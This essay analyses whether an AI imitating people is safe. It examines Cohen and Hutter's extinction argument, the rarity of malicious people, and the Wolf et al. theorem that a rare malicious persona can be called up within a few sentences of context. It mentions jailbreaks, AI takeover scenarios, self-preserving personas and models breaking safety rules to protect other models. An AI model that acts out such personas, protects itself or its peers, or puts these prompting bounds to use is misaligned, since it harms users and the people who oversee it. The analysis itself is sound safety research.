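# Whether the worst human behavior is already catastrophic when AI imitates it

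## What does it mean to say an imitator is no worse than the people it imitates?

Imitation learning means building AI systems that copy people. An *imitation learner*, or *imitator*, learns from records of what people did or wrote to predict what a person would do next in a given situation, and then does what it predicts. The people whose behavior it learns from are its *demonstrators*. The large language models behind today's chatbots start out as imitators. Developers train a neural network on an enormous body of mostly human text to predict each word from the words before it.

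Some researchers make the *human-ceiling argument*, which holds that a good imitator of people is safe because it should have the same limits they do. But people include fraudsters, manipulators, terrorists and aspiring autocrats, and an imitator that does nothing worse than they do might still do a great deal of harm, especially if anyone can use it on demand and run many copies.

### From predicting to imitating

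A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the network receives the start of something a person wrote, such as the first half of an email, and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the word the person actually wrote gets a slightly higher probability. After enough training on enough text, the network's probabilities track what people write. To generate text, software draws a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

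A predictor becomes an imitator when it acts on its predictions. For language models this step is trivial, as Byrnes (2026) points out in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), because the predicted word becomes the output word. A person who can predict what a friend will say still has to work their own larynx to say it. The step is also optional. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a design in which a network only estimates how likely statements are to be true, and separate code that people can inspect takes any actions. An imitator has no such separation, and it is trained to match whatever people wrote, including threats, whether or not it is true.

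### Cohen and Hutter's argument

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, give the human-ceiling argument an explicit form. Michael Cohen works at the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter at Google DeepMind. They argue that an advanced imitator would very likely not gain total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction from that position. Their case has three premises:

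1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If someone had, very few people in that position would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that gained total control and then allowed extinction would be a very poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Imitation training rewards only likeness to people, so better training should bring the system closer to a target that Cohen and Hutter call "fundamentally existentially safe". Events that would be improbable with a person acting should stay improbable with the imitator acting, and *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a formal bound for this relation. Reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to earn the highest score it can, favors competence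 instead of likeness, and Cohen and Hutter do regard highly capable long-term planners as an extinction threat. Even Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless researchers first make several breakthroughs, accepts that imitators are not ruthless by default, because the humans they copy are not ruthless.

The first premise, "no human has ever", covers everyone, including tyrants, while the second, "very few", allows exceptions and is therefore a claim about how common a motive is. The first premise is also about what people achieved, which is not the same as what they wanted. Grilo (2024) opened a discussion of the preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum under its own title, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, and Matthew Barnett replied that people had lacked the ability to take control, not necessarily the will.

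In the rest of their paper, Cohen and Hutter consider six arguments that imitators would cause extinction. Most involve a goal-seeking subroutine that forms inside the network and takes control of its output. None assumes malevolent demonstrators. The closest is an argument they draw from a short story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator infers from its context that it is the superintelligent AI in a story about AI takeover, and plays the part. They concede that a user could create such a context on purpose, as happened with ChaosGPT, a chatbot agent that its user told to destroy humanity. They answer that the imitator would then be copying a human author, and no human author knows how to take over the world, so the text would describe a takeover without containing a plan that works. This is a good answer, and because it depends only on what authors know, it would also hold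 for a malevolent author. But it gives no protection against crimes that human authors know how to commit.

### Three levels of harm

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion concerns extinction, and they use the word "existentially" in their title precisely. Many terrible harms fall short of extinction. Here, *large harm* means billions in losses or thousands of deaths, *global harm* means millions of deaths or lasting tyranny over many countries, and *existential harm* means human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control.

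The first premise holds without exception at the existential level. Its counterpart one level down is false, because although nobody has ruled the whole world, rulers have killed millions of people. At the level of large harm, the counterpart has many counterexamples. The third premise then supports the opposite conclusion, because an imitator that organized a mass killing or a billion-dollar fraud would be accurately imitating somebody.

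The argument also has a smaller gap at the existential level. Its three premises cover an imitator that first takes control and then lets humanity die, but someone could release an engineered plague without controlling anything. The first premise doesn't help rule out that route, so the argument depends on the second, the "very few" premise.

### The objection and the reply

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) devotes a section to the dangers of learning by imitation. Its claim that imitating people does not make a system trustworthy is consistent with the claim in Michael Cohen's other paper that imitators would probably not cause extinction.

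Their reasoning starts from the training data. People have goals, and not all people are benign, so a model that learns to continue human text learns malicious conduct along with grammar and reasoning. It learns to predict every type of person in the data, and the context selects which type appears. A *persona* is the kind of person a model is imitating at a given moment, as inferred from its context and training. A long prompt, or further training on chosen examples, can narrow the persona to a specific kind of person, "and not necessarily a benevolent one". The persona has goals even when nobody has mentioned any. The companies that run these models cannot anticipate every context, so they cannot anticipate every persona.

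The second half of the objection is that an imitator can have more reach than any person, even if its persona is never more malicious than some real person. The system that enacts the persona has learned from nearly all available text, can use software tools and search through options faster than any person, and can run as millions of instances that exchange information much faster than people can talk. Bengio and colleagues think that self-replication alone may be enough to carry an imitator past human capabilities. If they are right, an imitator with human motives could cause more harm than a person with the same motives.

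They also argue that ordinary self-preservation or ordinary moral flaws could be dangerous in a system with superhuman capabilities. The rarity of terrorists is a weaker objection to this version of the worry, but this version is also more speculative. The section's support for a persona that schemes to protect itself is a thought experiment about what some people would want in the AI's position. Its firmer evidence is that jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, often succeed. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitated human drives "could explain" some current misbehavior, such as models breaking safety rules to protect other models, though reinforcement learning is an obvious rival explanation.

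Geoffrey Miller put the objection most bluntly in the same forum discussion. He wrote that imitation could easily become an extinction risk if the people being imitated want extinction or mass death, and he listed groups he thought did, including violent religious extremists and racists who want other races gone.

Grilo answered that groups like these will not train the most powerful models, because doing so costs too much, and that the leading models imitate most humans, who do not favor causing extinction. The first answer does not address Miller's point, which was about the people in the data, since neither appearing in a training set nor typing a prompt takes a large budget. The second answer is the relevant one. On that view, malicious demonstrators are so rare, and so weakly represented in the data, that they hardly count. But Grilo deliberately limited this answer to extinction. He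 wrote that six billion deaths would be terrible but "still quite far from human extinction". That many deaths is a thousand times the level of global harm on the scale above.

### One mixture, two bounds

Whether rarity answers the objection depends on what an imitator does with rare people, and a little algebra makes this precise. Sort the demonstrators into two kinds, malicious and ordinary. Let α (alpha) be the *mixture weight* of the malicious kind: the share of the imitator's predictions that it receives before any context is given. An ideal imitator, one that matches its training data exactly, then gives any piece of behavior y the probability

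P(y) = α · M(y) + (1 − α) · O(y)

where M(y) is the probability that a malicious demonstrator would produce y, and O(y) is the probability that an ordinary one would. More kinds of people mean more terms, with weights that still add up to one. *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation* (2025) uses a sum of this form to simulate the responses of a whole population. Its weights depend on the context: the program compares the context with a short description of each persona and favors the closest matches. An ordinary language model contains no such explicit list of personas. The formula describes the distribution that training aims at, and a real network only approximates it.

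Context shifts the weights of the ideal imitator too. After a context x, Bayes's rule gives the malicious kind the weight

w(x) = α · M(x) / P(x)

which is larger than α whenever malicious people are likelier than the average demonstrator to have produced x.

This picture gives two limits on harm. The first, the *worst-case bound*, is set by the most harmful person in the data, however rare. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so in any context the imitator's probability of doing y is at most the larger of the two kinds' probabilities of doing y. This bound does not depend on the weight α. No prompt can push an ideal imitator past it, but it is high if the worst demonstrator is very harmful. Nobody can calculate the bound for a situation that no demonstrator ever faced, such as holding total power.

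The *average-case bound* limits expected harm, so rare kinds of people count only in proportion to their frequency. Suppose one demonstrator in a thousand is malicious and would do 1,000 units of harm given some opportunity, while the rest would do none. The expected harm is then 1 unit, although the worst case is 1,000.

The rarity reply justifies the average-case bound as long as contexts turn up in the same proportions as in the training data, because w(x) then averages exactly α. But a user can choose a context where w(x) is much higher. If malicious people are 1,000 times as likely as ordinary people to produce a context, the malicious weight there is about one half. Expected harm then rises from 1 unit to about 500, even though the data contains no more malicious people than before.

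Cohen and Hutter's first premise holds up well against hostile prompts because it is a worst-case claim. Their second is an average-case claim, so it doesn't hold up as well. Both bounds apply to a single run of the imitator, and neither limits how many times someone runs it.

### Pure imitators and deployed models

The mixture describes a pure imitator, but the models that companies sell are no longer pure imitators. After pretraining, the imitation stage, developers train the network further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, much of it by reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents that are penalized for straying from a purely predictive "base policy", the imitator they started as. People disagree about how much of the imitator remains.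 Byrnes attributes the models' abilities almost entirely to pretraining, while a commenter under his essay objected that reinforcement learning now makes up a growing share of the process. Evidence about deployed models therefore bears on pure imitators only indirectly, and it can mislead in either direction, because the later training may have produced a polite refusal or a trick for getting around a rule. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how chat models slip out of their default character, researchers had the chat model Qwen 3 32B play 275 different roles and gave it harmful requests. The model was more likely to comply when it was not acting as its usual Assistant, and the role of a demon produced more harmful answers than the role of an angel, though both were about equally far from the Assistant. The mixture picture would predict this, but the Assistant is largely a product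 of the later training, so a pure imitator would not give harmful answers at the same rates.

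## How rare are the worst people, and what has limited the harm they do?

In the rarity reply, the harm done by malicious people is a small part of a larger total. Whether it stays small depends on how many such people there are and how much harm each does, and there is some evidence on both.

### Three offenders

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme for decades through his investment firm in New York, paying customers who wanted their money back with other customers' deposits. Irving Picard, the court-appointed trustee who recovers money for the customers, says in *A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard* (2026) that the scheme defrauded them of about $20 billion. Federal prosecutors called it a $64.8 billion scheme (Fortune, 2016). Most of the difference comes from investments and balances that Madoff's firm invented on its statements, which made customers believe they owned far more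 than they had paid in.

The Madoff trustee's website lists about $15.485 billion in recoveries and recovery agreements as of August 21, 2026 (Madoff Trustee, 2026). A separate Justice Department fund paid over $4.3 billion to 40,930 victims in 127 countries. The lasting loss is therefore much smaller than either headline figure. Still, a $20 billion fraud is a large harm on the scale used here, even if victims get much of the money back years later.

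Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on September 11, 2001. The next largest terrorist attack in the records analyzed in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) killed about 500. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) reports that al-Qaeda's 1998 car bomb in Nairobi killed or injured over 5,200 people.

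Adolf Hitler's regime and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews and millions of other people, and Hitler started the Second World War in Europe. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a statistical review, reports that the Second World War as a whole caused 106.3 battle deaths for every 10,000 people in the countries that fought, or slightly over 1 percent of their combined population. That figure leaves out the murdered civilians. Hitler didn't cause all of those deaths, since Japan's war in Asia had its own origins, but his share is clearly global harm, though no one has ever caused existential harm.

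### A few events make up much of the total

The number of Jews the Nazis murdered is about 2,000 times the number of people al-Qaeda killed on 9/11. Gaps like this are normal in human violence, where death tolls are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that values many times the average turn up far more often than a bell curve would allow. Human height isn't heavy-tailed. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if it were, with about the same average, nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

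The deadliest terrorist attacks are rare but account for a disproportionate share of the deaths. Clauset and colleagues studied 9,101 attacks since 1968 that each killed at least one person. The average attack killed 4.35 people, while the largest, the 9/11 attack on New York, killed 2,749, about 7 percent of all the deaths. Among attacks that killed a dozen people or more, the sizes fit a *power law*: the frequency of attacks with x deaths is proportional to x^(−k), where k is about 2.4. Under this fit, raising the minimum death toll tenfold makes attacks only about 25 times as rare.

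A formula in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* turns the exponent into a share. If W is the fraction of the total that comes from the largest fraction P of events, then

W = P^((k − 2)/(k − 1))

When k is 2.4, the deadliest fifth of these larger attacks accounts for about 63 percent of the deaths, and the deadliest 1 percent accounts for about 27 percent.

The pattern of other terrorist attacks suggests that 9/11 was not a freak event. Clauset and Woodard removed it from a set of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, drew thousands of random resamples from the rest, and fitted a curve to the large attacks in each resample. Depending on the kind of curve, they estimated an 11 to 35 percent chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York. With the simplest power law, each deadly attack had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of being that large, which gives about a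 30 percent chance of at least one among 13,274 attacks.

The number of attempts therefore matters a lot. Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack on that scale between 2012 and 2021. They estimated 4 to 12 percent if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19 to 46 percent if there were 2,000, and 64 to 94 percent if there were 10,000.

Other statisticians published replies alongside the paper. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013) agrees that 9/11 was no outlier but points out how wide the forecasts are, from 0.04 to 0.94. White (2013), in a reply with the same title, doubts that anyone should predict rare events from past history alone. These criticisms are fair, and the shape of the curve is also uncertain. Clauset and colleagues had rejected the log-normal curve as an alternative to the power law in 2007,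 but Clauset and Woodard found that the data couldn't distinguish the two. A forecast this uncertain would be a poor basis for a budget. The finding that 9/11 was no outlier holds up better, because an attack of that size is unsurprising under every curve Clauset and Woodard tried.

Severity varies more widely among wars than among terrorist attacks. The review of power laws estimates the exponent for wars at 1.80, and a power law with an exponent below 2 has no finite average. Any list of recorded wars does have an average, but a single new war can raise it enormously. A study of violent conflict in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that the true average severity is probably at least three times the recorded average.

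Heavy tails are a problem for the average-case bound, which depends on how much harm a malicious person does on average. Nobody knows that average very well, because a handful of cases account for most of it. A sample of a thousand violent people that happens not to include a dictator will give an estimate that is much too low.

The size of an attack is a poor measure of the attacker's malice, though. Clauset and Woodard suggest that the processes behind the largest attacks may not be fundamentally different from those behind small ones. Someone who kills 3,000 people is probably not hundreds of times as malicious as someone who kills five. The two may differ mainly in their plans, resources and luck. If so, an AI could do the most harm without imitating the most hateful person in its training data.

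### How common are malevolent traits?

Psychologists mostly measure malice through personality traits, which people have to different degrees. Psychopathy combines callousness and lack of guilt with impulsive, antisocial behavior. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults from Western countries and estimated that 4.5 percent of the general population are psychopaths, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 7.9 percent. When they included only studies that used a common clinical checklist, the estimate fell to 1.2 percent. Critics say the checklist gives too much weight to criminal behavior, so part of the difference may be because it misses psychopaths who have no criminal record.

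Estimates of narcissistic personality disorder, which involves an inflated sense of importance and a readiness to exploit people, depend even more on the definition. Trull and colleagues (2010) found it in 6.2 percent of 43,093 American adults when they required at least one symptom to cause trouble in the person's work or social life. Requiring every symptom to cause distress or impairment lowered the estimate from the same data to 1.0 percent. Winsper and colleagues (2020) combined this stricter figure with other studies and arrived at 1.9 percent. Roughly 2 percent or more is a reasonable summary for both conditions, but it is not an estimate of how many people are dangerous.

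Moshagen and colleagues (2018) proposed a broader measure. Almost all the dark traits correlate with one another, so they suggested that a single tendency lies behind them, the Dark Factor: pursuing one's own interests ruthlessly, even at the cost of harm to others, while holding beliefs that justify it. Their website offers a survey in which people rate 16 statements from 1 to 5. A person who gives the darker answer to every statement, without ever choosing the strongest option, scores 4, and only about 3 percent of those who take the survey score that high or higher. A public dataset with answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries includes these results:

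| What the respondent reports | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of going to hell too | 16.7% |
| Would take a punch so that a disliked person gets two | 21.1% |
| Would not be very uncomfortable hurting people | 11.8% |
| Does not find it hard to watch someone suffer | 11.4% |

These numbers could be wrong in either direction. People who take an online survey about their dark side are not a random sample, and perhaps 4 percent of them answered insincerely. But people tend to hide such traits, and those with the worst traits have the most reason to lie. The first statement is also vague about who should suffer. Some respondents may have been thinking of a war criminal or an abusive former partner, and wishing suffering on such a person is ugly but very different from terrorism.

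Malevolent people may also be more common in positions where they can do damage. In the pooled psychopathy data, prevalence was 12.9 percent in samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives. But the impulsiveness that often goes with psychopathy should make it harder to gain and keep power. Nearly all the evidence comes from democracies, and dictatorships may select their leaders for ruthlessness much more strongly.

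### From trait to wish to act

A trait is a lasting disposition, a wish is a desire for a particular outcome, and an act is what someone does. Many callous people don't want to hurt anyone, and many people who want to hurt someone never do, even if the wish lasts for years.

Small harmful acts are fairly common. In a long-running German household survey, about 12 percent of respondents in 2021 said that they take revenge when someone does them a serious wrong. Acts that cause large harm are much rarer. The database that Clauset and Woodard used contains 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks in 40 years, and only about 8 percent of attacks in the last ten of those years killed ten people or more. Even on the generous assumption that each of the 13,274 attacks needed 100 different people, there would have been only 1.3 million participants. The world had about two billion adults when the period began.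 If the survey results held worldwide, 3 percent of those adults, or 60 million people, would have given the worrying answers, which is about 46 people for every participant in deadly terrorism.

Fraud is more common, but prosecutions are still rare. The Justice Department press release *Five Former Employees Of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities Found Guilty* (2014) reports nearly 15,000 defendants in federal financial fraud cases over three years, or about one American adult in 16,000. The true number of fraudsters must be higher, because many escape prosecution, as Madoff did for decades. But it would have to be several hundred times higher to match the prevalence of psychopathy.

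The reply that the worst people are rare is right about acts, especially the worst ones. It is weaker about traits and wishes, which are common enough that most people have probably met someone who scores high on them. The difference matters for an imitator because it learns from what people write, and people write down many wishes they never carry out. However, none of the surveys measures the wish for everybody to die, which would matter most for extinction and is very different from wanting some people to suffer.

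People without malevolent traits also do terrible things. Genocides need many participants. Some of the instigators may well be psychopaths, but other people take part because they have come to believe that the victims are dangerous or less than human, or because refusing would put their families at risk. The ordinary demonstrators' term O(y) in the mixture formula therefore isn't zero for atrocities. Sorting people into malicious and ordinary simplifies the algebra, but it obscures how ordinary people in a bad enough situation do much of the work.

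### How much text do malicious people write?

Applying the average-case bound to a language model requires knowing what share of its training text was written by malicious people. There appears to be no good estimate of that share for web text, and the prevalence of malevolent traits is a poor substitute.

An imitator learns from text, and some people write much more than others. A prolific propagandist influences the imitator more than a thousand people who never post anything. Most of what a malicious person writes is also harmless. A fraudster's everyday emails look like anyone else's, and his most damaging messages probably went to victims in private. Researchers can't easily find malicious authors by looking for cruel opinions, because dark traits can go together with sincere moral convictions. Stalin repeatedly risked his life and prison for the communist cause, and Hitler tried to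 put dinner guests off meat by describing the suffering of animals.

People without malice write a lot about malice. The press release about Madoff's employees explains how two of them used old share prices from the *Wall Street Journal* to invent backdated trades that produced the returns Madoff had chosen in advance. Prosecutors wrote it, but a system that learned to predict it would learn something about how to run a Ponzi scheme. A system would also learn about harmful behavior from novels with convincing villains, histories of genocide and interviews with reformed criminals.

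Suppose that 2 percent of authors are malicious, that they write as much as everyone else, and that their malice is visible in 1 percent of what they write. Openly malicious text by these authors would then make up one word in 5,000. In a training set of ten trillion words, that is two billion words, or roughly 20,000 long books. Both percentages are invented and could be off by a factor of ten or more. Unless they are off by far more than that, malicious writing is a tiny share of the data but still enough for a model to learn a lot from.

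### Has nobody taken over the world because nobody could?

The survey data cannot show what people would do with far more power than anyone has ever had. Matthew Barnett's objection to Cohen and Hutter on the Effective Altruism Forum concerned this question, and he then had a longer argument with a defender of the paper.

Barnett agreed with the paper's conclusion but not with its reasoning. He argued that if only a lack of ability has kept people from taking control, history provides "zero data" on what a person would do if they suddenly could. He thought some people would certainly choose to subjugate everyone else. He expected imitators to be safe because he doubted they would get godlike powers, but he added that this is a weak kind of safety, since any AI design is safe if it lacks the power to do harm.

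The defender answered that the lack of desire is real. A random person given $10 million would probably put it in an index fund instead of gambling it for a chance at $10 trillion, because more money soon stops making much difference to their own or their family's happiness. People also gain power slowly, so an imitator that suddenly seized a lot of it would be a bad imitation. The defender accepted that the data are missing in a sense, but was still confident that hardly anyone would choose extinction. People like power partly because they like praise, and nobody would be left to praise them after extinction.

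Barnett agreed that diminishing returns would probably keep humanlike AIs from taking very large risks. But he wrote that plenty of people want wealth and power, and that they gain power slowly because they have no way to gain it fast. When the defender said that very few people would want $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, Barnett disagreed. He conceded that fewer than half might want it, but he would be surprised if the figure were under 10 percent and very surprised if it were under 1 percent.

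Neither of them had data for these percentages, and I don't think the forum exchange could have produced any. The historical cases do support Barnett's point about ability, at least for the people who matter most. Hitler stopped conquering countries because armies defeated him, not because he had enough of them. The index-fund argument describes a typical person well, but the people who take over countries aren't typical.

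The disagreement matters for predicting how a more capable imitator would behave. If limited desires have held people back, an imitator with much greater abilities would still behave modestly most of the time. But if people have mainly lacked the ability to do more harm, that protection weakens as abilities grow. The defender also argues, without relying on motives, that a single imitator would have trouble taking control of all the others, because there would be many of them, none would become nearly omnipotent overnight, and new technology usually spreads through the economy.

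The two of them nearly agreed about extinction, since Barnett was also "pretty confident" that the vast majority of people wouldn't want it. He only denied that history gives strong evidence for this. The widest gap in Cohen and Hutter's argument is tyranny. Their second premise is only about extinction, so it leaves out people who would keep humanity alive and rule it forever, which would be existential harm even if nobody died.

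### What has limited the harm

The historical record includes only the harm that people managed to do despite every obstacle. Clauset and Woodard note that their data contain only attacks that happened, so their estimates already reflect past prevention. The main obstacles are that an offender has one body and limited hours, needs accomplices, risks detection and punishment, meets organized opposition and eventually dies. Many would-be offenders also lack the skill.

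Having only one body limits the harm a person can do, most clearly in a suicide attack. The nineteen men who hijacked four planes on 9/11 died that day, so none of them could do it again. Madoff was limited by the time it takes to fake paperwork. A Ponzi scheme needs a plausible statement for every customer, and one of his employees alone managed hundreds of accounts that supposedly held about $8.5 billion in total.

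Bernard Madoff needed accomplices for his fraud. In 2014 a jury convicted five of his former employees, and nine other defendants had already pleaded guilty. Two of the five were programmers, who wrote software that invented order times and transaction details to fool inspectors. The US Attorney, Preet Bharara, said the fraud "could not have been the work of one person". Needing accomplices limits harm because they can refuse, make mistakes or talk to the police, and each new one adds to the risk. But this limit failed badly in Madoff's case. According to the Justice Department, the fraud went back at least to the early 1970s, and it came to light only in 2008. Hitler needed and got far more people, including police, railway officials, camp guards and millions of soldiers.

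Detection was no more reliable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, had many chances to catch Bernard Madoff. The SEC Office of Inspector General's report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, but none was thorough and competent. The report found no evidence that SEC staff had improper ties to Madoff that influenced this work. A summary from the Office of Justice Programs concludes that with proper follow-up the SEC could have uncovered the scheme well before Madoff confessed. A judge eventually sentenced him to 150 years in prison, but punishment can't deter someone who plans to die in an attack, and it hardly applied to Hitler while he controlled the courts and the police.

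Organized opposition stopped some people whom the law couldn't. The combined armies of several of the world's largest powers needed years to remove Hitler. On 9/11, passengers on the fourth plane improvised an attack on the hijackers, and the plane crashed near Shanksville, Pennsylvania, without reaching its target. The United States then reorganized its whole national security apparatus, as Clauset and colleagues point out, which made a repeat harder. This kind of opposition takes time to form, and it requires people to notice that something is wrong. Madoff's customers had no reason to organize against him because they were getting reassuring statements every month.

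Death limits the harm any one person can do. NBC Miami reported that Madoff died in prison in 2021, though his fraud had ended years before. Hitler killed himself on April 30, 1945, and Germany surrendered about a week later. Al-Qaeda, however, carried on under a new leader after American forces killed its founder, Osama bin Laden, in 2011.

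## Can a rare kind of person be called up on purpose?

A user can choose the context, so how well rarity protects against a very rare kind of person depends on how hard it is to find a context that favors that kind. In the mixture picture this takes surprisingly little work, because the work grows only with the logarithm of the rarity.

### Each sentence multiplies the odds

Bayes's rule is easiest to follow in odds. Before any context, the odds of the malicious kind are α to 1 − α, which is almost the same as α when α is small. After a context x, they become

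odds = α/(1 − α) × M(x)/O(x)

with M for malicious and O for ordinary demonstrators, as before. For a text of several sentences, M(x)/O(x) is a product with one factor per sentence. Each sentence that fits the malicious kind better than the rest therefore multiplies the odds again.

People reason the same way about an anonymous letter. A remark about the weather is almost no evidence of whether the writer is a fraudster, because everyone makes such remarks. But if the writer proudly describes cheating pensioners, a sensible reader will be nearly sure after a few sentences, even though fraudsters write very few of the world's letters.

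Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely to come from a malicious demonstrator as from an ordinary one. After n sentences, the odds are even when e^n is about a million, which takes about 14 sentences (ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8). If the malicious kind were a thousand times rarer, it would take only about seven more. The table shows the malicious kind's share of the predictions, w(x), under the same assumption.

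| Sentences of context | α = one in a thousand | α = one in a million | α = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 14 | 99.9% | 55% | 0.1% |
| 21 | nearly 100% | 99.9% | 57% |
| 28 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99.9% |

The change is also sudden. With α at one in a million, the malicious share is only 2 percent after 10 sentences but over 98 percent after 18. Someone who tested the imitator only with short contexts would conclude that it was safe.

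Even extreme rarity doesn't help much. If all eight billion people alive had contributed equally to the data and only one of them was malicious, it would take about 23 sentences to reach even odds. Nobody knows the true share of malicious text on the web, but this matters less because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 changes the answer by fewer than five sentences.

The strength of the evidence matters much more. If each sentence were only 1.1 times as likely to come from a malicious demonstrator as from anyone else, it would take about 145 sentences to go from odds of one in a million to even odds. If each were ten times as likely, it would take six.

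Rarity protects well against accidents. Averaged over everything ordinary people write, M(x)/O(x) is at most 1, so at most one ordinary text in a million can have a ratio of a million or more. If α is one in a million, ordinary users of an ideal imitator would therefore almost never reach even odds by accident, although real models sometimes take on malicious personas unasked for other reasons. This limit does not apply to a user who is searching for a text with a high ratio.

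### The theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They assume that every sentence has a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behavior, such as honesty. They then split a language model's predictions into an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part, which correspond to M and O here. The theorem uses three main quantities:

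- α is the mixture weight of the ill-behaved part before any context.
- β is the *distinguishability* of the two parts. In text that the ill-behaved part would write, each new sentence must raise the natural logarithm of M/O by more than β on average, however long the text already is.
- ε is the tolerance: how close the whole model's expected score must come to the ill-behaved part's worst guaranteed level.

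That level is a negative number, γ. Wolf and colleagues require the ill-behaved part to have an expected score of γ or lower in every context. They prove that some context then exists after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε, and that its length in sentences need be no more than about

(1/β) × ln(4/(αε))

On average, n sentences written by the ill-behaved part raise ln(M/O) by more than nβ, so at least one text of n sentences must raise it by that much. Wolf and colleagues then show that if O(x)/M(x) is at most some small number r, the whole model's expected score is within 2r(1 − α)/α of the ill-behaved part's. Setting r to αε/4 makes this gap smaller than ε. Getting O(x)/M(x) down to r takes ln(1/r)/β sentences, which is the length in the formula.

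With β equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.1, the length is about 17.5 sentences when α is one in a million and 10.6 when α is one in a thousand. The first figure is higher than the 14 sentences in the example above because the theorem's target is more than even odds. After 17.5 sentences, the odds are about 40 to 1 in favor of the ill-behaved part. As before, making that part a thousand times rarer adds about seven sentences.

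The formula gives an upper bound on context length, so shorter contexts may work. β can matter more than α because doubling β halves the length, while doubling the rarity adds only ln(2)/β, or about 0.7 sentences when β is 1.

Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to three common precautions. Each one lengthens the context a user needs to elicit the bad behavior, but none prevents it. If the developer puts instructions about good behavior at the start of every context, the length the user needs grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies count as evidence for the well-behaved part, and the user has to outweigh them. If the developer samples n answers and shows only the best one, the user needs about ln(n)/β more sentences. When β is 1, choosing among 100 answers would require fewer than five extra sentences from the user.

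They also tried to measure these quantities in Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. Nobody can separate the two parts of a real model, so they used stand-ins, separate models trained to show one side of a trait. For traits such as agreeableness, they estimated that ln(1/α) was between 18 and 30, which puts α between about one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion. They estimated that β was between 5 and 20, far above the 1 in the example. For the chat version with 13 billion parameters, the fitted values predicted that agreeable behavior would give way after about three sentences, and the observed length was similar. The developer's default instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

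These values of β are probably too high for real people. At a β of 5, an average sentence multiplies the odds by about 150, and at a β of 20, by almost 500 million. Models trained on a few hundred statements of one opinion differ from each other far more sharply than a fraudster's writing differs from an honest person's. Disagreeableness is also very different from terrorism. The experiment is decent evidence that the mechanism works in a real model, but weak evidence about how many sentences it would take to call up a dangerous persona.

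Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model, which had been through safety training, than in the pretrained model. They conjecture that this training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behavior. If so, the first effect would raise the bound and the second would lower it. For example, if safety training cut α from one in a thousand to one in a billion but raised β from 1 to 5, with ε at 0.1, the bound would fall from 10.6 sentences to about 4.9, so the safer-looking model would be easier to prompt into bad behavior.

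### Prompting a predictor that behaves like a mixture

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result with a different approach. Marcus Hutter co-wrote both this paper and the human-ceiling argument. The paper considers a network trained to predict sequences from many sources, called tasks. A task could be a coin with a particular bias or, in this report's terms, a kind of person. Minimizing prediction error during training pushes the network toward an ideal Bayesian predictor, which weights each task by how well it explains the context so far.

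If the target is a single task with a positive weight in pretraining, they show that some sequence of ordinary tokens (the word pieces a model reads) brings the predictor as close as desired to the best predictor for that task. The sequence does this by concentrating nearly all the weight on the target. As in the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, any positive starting weight is enough, however small.

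According to Genewein and colleagues, a context generally can't hold the predictor at a chosen blend of several tasks, because evidence tends to concentrate the weight on one. It also can't produce a task that had zero weight and that requires behavior unlike anything in the mixture. A malicious user can therefore use a context to take the imitator up to the worst-case bound but no further.

Researchers tested this with small networks that had learned to predict flips of coins with random biases. They tried every sequence of six ordinary tokens, and none made the networks predict a coin with a bias of 0.2 as well as possible. Six flips are too few to pin down a bias, so this result fits the theory, which guarantees success only with a long enough context. No prefix the researchers used produced the best predictions for an even mixture of two coins either, but retraining the weights did. People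 who can retrain a model are therefore not limited to what its original mixture contained.

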